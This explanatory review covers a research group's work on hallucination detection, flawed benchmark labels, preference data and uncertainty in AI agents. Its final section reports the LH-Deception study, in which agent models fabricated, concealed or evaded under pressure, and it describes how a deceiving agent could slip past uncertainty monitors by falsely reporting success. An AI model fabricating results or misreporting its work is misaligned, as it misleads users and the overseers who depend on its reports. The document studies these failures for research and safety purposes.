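With LLaMA-3.1-8b, TSV achieved an AUROC of 84.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 70.6% for HaloScope. Labels for all the training answers would have raised TSV's score only to 85.5%. On NQ Open, a set of real Google queries, TSV scored 76.1% and HaloScope 62.7%. In a stricter test of transfer than HaloScope's, a vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% for one trained on TriviaQA itself.

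HaloScope looks weaker in this comparison than it did in 2024. It scored 70.6% on TruthfulQA, slightly below the 71.4% for perplexity, a simple measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own words. HaloScope had earlier beaten perplexity by more than 20 points on LLaMA-2-7b-chat.

The unlabelled answers also made only a modest difference. The vector and the 32 labelled examples alone reached 80.9%, and the unlabelled answers added 3.3 points. Without the vector, the same training scored about 52%, with or without unlabelled answers.

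Some theory supports the value of labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (2025)* shows that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to the classical problem of identifying a language from examples, which is known to be very hard. Reliable detection becomes possible if the detector also trains on false statements labelled as false. The theorem concerns whether a detector can eventually tell if a model hallucinates at all, so it doesn't rule out a useful ranking of individual answers. But the result suggests that HaloScope's success depends on how a particular model arranges its embeddings, which would help explain why HaloScope's results vary so much.

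### Problems with the tests

Every AUROC above depends on which answers were labeled truthful. Du and colleagues labeled the thousands of answers automatically. They compared each one with a reference answer using BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, and counted it as truthful if the similarity exceeded 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines what happens when such labels are wrong. It mainly criticizes ROUGE, an older measure based on overlapping words. The researchers had people judge 200 answers, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their judgments far better than ROUGE did (0.723 against 0.142 on the researchers' agreement score). The researchers had deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

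They then graded six detectors with both kinds of label. The headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity with the model Mistral, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop from the original score, and the 45.9% comes from dividing by the lower score instead. Some results improved under the new labels, including the average for perplexity with a Llama model.

Answer length explains part of the problem. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and ROUGE marked every answer of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as wrong, even correct ones, so a detector that only tracked length would look good. When GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, the average length of a model's answers gave an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a respected method that measures how much the meaning varies across several answers, scored 0.773 and 0.732.

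HaloScope wasn't among the six detectors, and BLEURT wasn't among the main measures in the comparison, so the 45.9% figure isn't direct evidence about Li's work. The concern still applies, because EigenScore, which uses a model's internal numbers as HaloScope does, correlated strongly with answer length (0.826 and 0.894), which Du and colleagues don't list among their baselines. They report similar results with ROUGE labels, but those results offer little support if ROUGE itself is unreliable. Park and colleagues have a better defence for TSV, because they report that it also performed well when GPT-4o graded the answers.

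A later study, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), did include HaloScope among the 22 detectors it compared. HaloScope did no better than guessing on five question sets, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, and scored 0.67 on a sixth, HaluBench.

However, they may not have tested the same method. They describe HaloScope's score as reconstruction error, which measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions, whereas the original score measures how far it extends along them. Their description also leaves out the trained classifier, though it may be out of date, since they mention a rerun with "corrected official code". Four of their six collections put prewritten correct and false answers in the prompt, while HaloScope was designed to learn from a model's own answers. Their 0.51 on TruthfulQA isn't a direct replication of the 78.64%.

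Hussain and Kantarcioglu's broader warning is sound. In HaluEval, a popular collection, comparing the wording of the false and correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the language model. High scores on such a test are weak evidence of what goes on inside a model.

Their results also support using labels. SAPLMA, a simple classifier trained on labelled embeddings, scored 0.91 on HaluBench. It also beat HaloScope on all four datasets in Park and colleagues' tests with LLaMA, though by as little as 0.1 points. But labels don't solve the problem everywhere. SAPLMA scored only 0.46 on RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents.

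### When human feedback is unreliable

A detector can flag a false answer, but it doesn't make the model less likely to produce one. Reducing false answers is part of alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people want. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this second model rates highly.

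In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a position paper from Li's group, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have concentrated on algorithms and paid too little attention to the preference data. They re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of human preferences, and identified six sources of unreliability.

Some choices were plain mistakes. When one user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities, the annotator preferred an answer about more board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Others were harder to call wrong. Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the disagreements among their own annotators to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective questions or missing context.

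The remaining two sources arise when both answers are bad. Of these cases, 39% involved harmful suggestions and 36% involved misinformation or irrelevant suggestions. The original annotators could not reject both answers, just as the driving model had to choose a category for the helicopter. If both answers contain falsehoods, a forced choice can teach the language model to prefer one of them.

A "both are bad" option would be an easy improvement that lets annotators abstain. Disagreement over criteria is different, because two people can want different things without either being mistaken. Discarding those cases as noise would make the data more consistent but less representative, and Yeh and colleagues want it to be both. HaloScope and TSV address only uncertainty about facts, not uncertainty about what people want.

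### Safety as part of training

By 2025, language models had become the group's main subject. On her University of Wisconsin–Madison homepage, Li describes its current emphasis as large language models and models that also handle images, and lists understanding "when they fail" among its aims. Her graduate course, *CS762 Advanced Deep Learning*, has the same description in 2025 as in 2022, with reliability as one topic among several. But the 2025 learning outcomes include language models, AI safety and foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks).

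In April 2025, Li also co-organised an ICLR workshop in Singapore, *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*. The van der Schaar Lab (2025), whose leader spoke there, said the workshop aimed to define and evaluate uncertainty quantification for such models. The definition was still under discussion, which shows that the problem was much less settled than OOD detection for images.

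At a US National Science Foundation workshop in February 2025, Li and her colleague Jerry Zhu presented a project that joins the two areas. Their slides, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (2025), begin with a driving model that is overconfident about an unknown object. The example is labeled "Billboard, 95%, Safe to drive beyond" and links to a video of a Tesla nearly running into a train, though the slides don't show that the Tesla's software made this mistake. The slides then move to models that answer questions about pictures, which also perform poorly when the pictures differ from their training data.

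The project has three parts. One uses wild data that researchers have already collected, another uses wild data as it arrives so a model can adapt during deployment, and the last extends the work to foundation models. For all three, Li and Zhu hold that "Safety should be a built-in objective" rather than an afterthought or an add-on.

Energy training fits that principle because it changes the classifier itself. HaloScope and TSV, the main hallucination detectors from Li's group at the time, don't fit it because they are add-ons that leave the language model's weights alone and judge an answer after the model has written it. The group used add-ons because, while it could retrain a small image classifier in minutes, few universities can afford to train a large language model from scratch.

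## Uncertainty and deception in AI agents (2025 to 2026)

By the end of 2025, Li aimed to do more than detect failures. She writes on her homepage about language-model systems that are "reliable by design", with behaviour that people can rigorously understand and control from training to deployment. She lists three lines of work. One is on agents, which are language models that act over many turns by calling tools and talking to users. Another is on reliability while a model is running, and covers hallucination, deception and unfaithful reasoning (stated reasons that don't match how the model reached its answer). The third is on post-training, in which developers use rewards to shape a model that has already learned to predict text.

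Her earlier University of Wisconsin-Madison page centred on out-of-distribution data, uncertainty and new categories in the "open world". The newer description adds deception, omits out-of-distribution data and the open world, and includes uncertainty only under agents.

In April 2026 Li co-organised *Agentic AI in the Wild*, an ICLR workshop in Rio de Janeiro whose closing panel asked whether people can trust AI agents with critical tasks. The organisers defined hallucination as output inconsistent with "facts or user intent", so an agent that books a real flight on the wrong day would count as hallucinating.

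### From one answer to a chain of actions

Flight booking is also the main example in the group's paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Oh, Park and colleagues. Li is the last author of the paper, which appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. A traveller asks an agent for a flight. The agent requests the traveller's ID, looks up their records and searches for options. It must then either book something or ask about dates, budget and layovers.

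HaloScope and similar detectors score one finished answer, which is too late for an AI agent. By the time the agent reports that it has booked a flight, the airline may have charged the traveller. A single score also doesn't show whether the error began with a vague request, a bad search or a misread reply.

Oh and colleagues describe the task as a chain of turns. On each turn *i*, the agent takes an action Aᵢ, such as asking a question, searching a database, making a booking or reasoning privately. It then receives an observation Oᵢ, such as the traveller's reply or the search results. The state Eᵢ consists of the conversation so far and the airline's database, which the agent can read only through its tools.

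The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If uncertainty is the negative logarithm of probability, the product becomes a sum:

U(total) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

E₀ is the task specification and O₀ is the traveller's opening request. The total uncertainty is therefore the sum of the uncertainties of the initial query, every action and every observation. With one question and one answer, it reduces to U(O₀) + U(A₁ | O₀). Most existing methods for language models measure only the second term and do not account for the possibility that the question is ambiguous.

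### Why asking a question should lower the total

Suppose the traveller doesn't mention a date and eight dates are equally likely. One agent is certain to ask for the date, so its action adds 0 bits of uncertainty, but the reply adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Another agent picks a date with probability 0.9 and books it. That adds 0.15 bits, and the predictable confirmation message adds almost nothing. The totals make the second agent look far less uncertain, although it has a seven in eight chance of having booked the wrong day.

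The arithmetic is correct, but the total measures how unpredictable the transcript is. The traveller cares about how much doubt remains over the right flight, and their reply cut that doubt from 3 bits to zero. The total can never fall, because no term in the sum can be negative. An average over turns can fall, but it still doesn't distinguish asking from guessing.

Oh and colleagues propose a fix called information gating, which subtracts uncertainty when an action seeks information from the user or a tool and is consistent with the conversation and the airline's policy. The amount subtracted is the information the reply carries about the opening request. All other actions, including private reasoning and making the booking, still add uncertainty. The paper's first version, in February 2026, centred on this idea, but after feedback the group moved it to an appendix and broadened the paper.

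Gating correctly counts questions as reducing uncertainty. But Oh and colleagues only sketch how to build it, with sample prompts for classifying actions, and do not test whether it predicts failure. The formula also counts information about the wording of the opening request, whereas the agent needs to learn what the traveller wants. If the request never mentioned a date, the reply "12 May" may reveal little about the request's wording, even though it gives the agent the date it needs for the booking.

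### The pilot on τ²-bench

Oh and colleagues tested existing measures in a pilot on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the openly available Kimi-K2.5, each attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once. Kimi-K2.5 also played the customer.

They tested three estimators, each averaged over the run. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the agent's own words were. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. Stated confidence is the probability the agent gave, when prompted on every turn, that its current action was correct. The last three columns give the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

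| Agent and tasks | Tasks solved | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The retail results are close to guessing, and two of Kimi-K2.5's are slightly worse than guessing. Kimi-K2.5's telecom results look better but depend on only four failed runs. Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty even fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

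The pilot was small and used models that are no longer the strongest. Oh and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 partly because most newer commercial models don't consistently reveal their output probabilities, which also limits two of the three estimators. All three estimators cover only the agent's actions, so the pilot left out the customer's half of each turn. When the group used the agent model to estimate how predictable the customer's messages were, the results differed markedly from the simulator's own probabilities. A separate model told to predict the next message came closer in many cases.

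Nor could the pilot show where a run went wrong. Of 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four judge every turn.

### Independent evidence that step scores don't add up

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps in a study also titled *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs, so the researchers recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint.

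They also show that combining perfectly calibrated confidence scores for each step can give a badly calibrated score for the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same coin toss lands heads. The right confidence for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. The step scores are the same in both cases because they contain no information about how the errors are related.

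The dependence between an agent's steps also affects Li's work on formal confidence guarantees for language models, which the research funder Schmidt Sciences supports. The work uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The standard guarantee assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Lin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent, because each step depends on the earlier ones.

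Even an accurate uncertainty score may not be enough for an agent to choose its next step, because it should ask the user if the request is unclear but search if a fact is missing. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that high uncertainty may also be harmless, since several next steps can be equally good. For example, the booking agent could ask about the date or the budget first. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, also argue that the traditional split between ambiguity in the task and gaps in the model's knowledge is too limited for agents that talk to users.

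Lin and colleagues prefer to estimate whether intervening now would improve the outcome. They note that Oh and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for abstaining or deferring, which is surprising because abstention was central to Li's earlier work. Oh and colleagues do discuss such responses among their applications. A clinical agent could call in a doctor when uncertainty grows, and a coding agent could undo a change that makes it less certain.

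### The progress advantage

Li offered a different signal in an online talk on 24 July 2026 for Cohere Labs, *Does Your Agent Know It's Lost?* She called it the "progress advantage" and described it as a free by-product of the reinforcement learning that developers already use in post-training. The method comes from Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. (The second author is Wendi Li; Sharon Li is the last.)

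In this kind of training, developers start from a reference model and reward it for good results, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Let Q(s, a) be the reward that the model can expect from now on if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, after subtracting later penalties. Training seeks the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

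where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution raises the probability of actions with a high Q and lowers the rest:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is also the value of the situation before the model acts. Dividing by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

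The right-hand side is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the situation's starting value. The left-hand side needs only the two models' probabilities. If the trained booking agent asks for a date with probability 0.6 and the reference model does so with probability 0.2, the score is β log 3, or about 1.1β. If the trained agent books immediately with probability 0.1 and the reference model does so with probability 0.4, the score is about −1.4β. Outsiders rarely know β, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

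Earlier researchers had used the same ratio to recover the reward itself. That works when a model writes text alone, because each word fully determines the next situation, but not when a customer or a tool can reply in several ways. The ratio still recovers the advantage in that case, because Q already averages over the possible replies.

The method scores every token, then combines those scores into one for the step or the whole run. In one of several tests, Oh and colleagues had an agent attempt each task eight times and used the score to choose which attempt to keep. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the average success rate across four benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. About three quarters of that gain came from online shopping and airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single attempt using the model's most likely words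 did at least as well as choosing by score.

They also used the score to predict whether a τ²-bench run would succeed. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, acting as a judge.

| Agent | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, Claude | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
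| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

These figures are better than those in the earlier pilot, though the agents differ. The score also beat the confidence-based methods in every column. On retail, however, the Claude judge was far ahead for three of the four agents, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the score predicts success much better than all the baselines, including Claude. The airline results are also noisier, since they cover only 50 tasks, compared with 114 for retail.

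Neither of the two models used to compute the score has to be the agent itself. A Gemma4-4B pair scored runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727, respectively. An outsider could therefore monitor an agent without access to its internal probabilities.

Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the results, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the baselines. The derivation assumes that training reached the best possible solution and that the reference model is the one training started from. Companies rarely release that model, so the main experiments use the nearest public version.

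In a controlled test, the group trained a small model on two puzzle games and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work, scoring with the true reference model picked a successful attempt every time, while scoring with a public substitute beat random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works 80% of the time, even scoring with the true reference fell well short of the best possible choice. The FrozenLake result is a concern for agents because unpredictable replies are the reason for using the advantage.

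An advantage alone is also not enough to support the title of Li's talk. It rates each action relative to the situation, so it leaves out the task's initial difficulty and any bad luck along the way. An agent that faces a sold-out flight can act sensibly, score well and still fail.

### When the model may know the truth

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Li's group with Amazon, looked for agents that mislead rather than agents that make mistakes without noticing. A "performer" model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional start-up, from market research to a launch plan. A "supervisor" model gave feedback, allowed up to three attempts per task and kept a running trust score for the performer.

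About half the time, an event added pressure, such as part of a survey going missing (low level) or all the research data being lost (critical level). After the run, a third model, GPT-5, audited the full history and flagged any attempt that contained fabrication, concealment or evasion.

Across 20 runs for each of 11 models, the share of flagged attempts ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324, with GPT-4o at 63.7%. Fabrication was the most common type. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 20.7% under low pressure to 47.8% under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% to 64.7% and then fell to 50.6% at the critical level, but the margins of error were too wide to establish that pattern. At the critical level, GPT-4o tended to generate reminders to be honest.

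Across four models, the auditor flagged an average of 7.1 percentage points more attempts when it read the whole history than when it read only the step after each event.

The absolute rates are less informative than the ranking. When Xu and colleagues changed the scenario from a start-up to planning a hackathon, three models kept their order but their rates rose sharply, with o4-mini's going from 31.3% to 55.7%. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems.

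A bigger problem is that the flagged behaviour may not have been deception. In one example, Qwen3-235B wrote that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason and cited a file that contained no such figure. An ordinary hallucination would look the same. Xu and colleagues count such cases as deception when the event gave the model something to gain from a falsehood, so they infer intent from the incentive. Under the auditor's rules, presenting outside information as internal data also counts as fabrication, which could catch careless sourcing.

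Three experts labelled 155 rounds, and their agreement with the auditor was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.732, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they judged the same kind of visible evidence, which shows that a statement was false or misleading but not what the model had represented internally. Models with higher deception rates also earned less trust from the supervisor. That result is partly built into the setup, since the supervisor's instructions define deception in much the same way as the auditor's.

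If some of these cases are real deception, they are hard to fit into the idea of a model that knows what it doesn't know. The booking agent, for example, could reserve the wrong day, see the error in the database and still tell the traveller that all is well. It would have all the information it needed and might be highly certain of every word, in which case an uncertainty threshold would let the message through. Asking the agent for its confidence wouldn't help either, because it could misreport that too.

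The progress advantage has a related weakness, because it measures progress towards whatever training rewarded. If the reward favoured reports that satisfied a supervisor, a convincing false report could score well. Detecting the falsehood would require comparing the report with the database, or with evidence from inside the model of what it had registered. Xu and colleagues gave their auditor only the visible history and left checks of the model's reasoning to future work.
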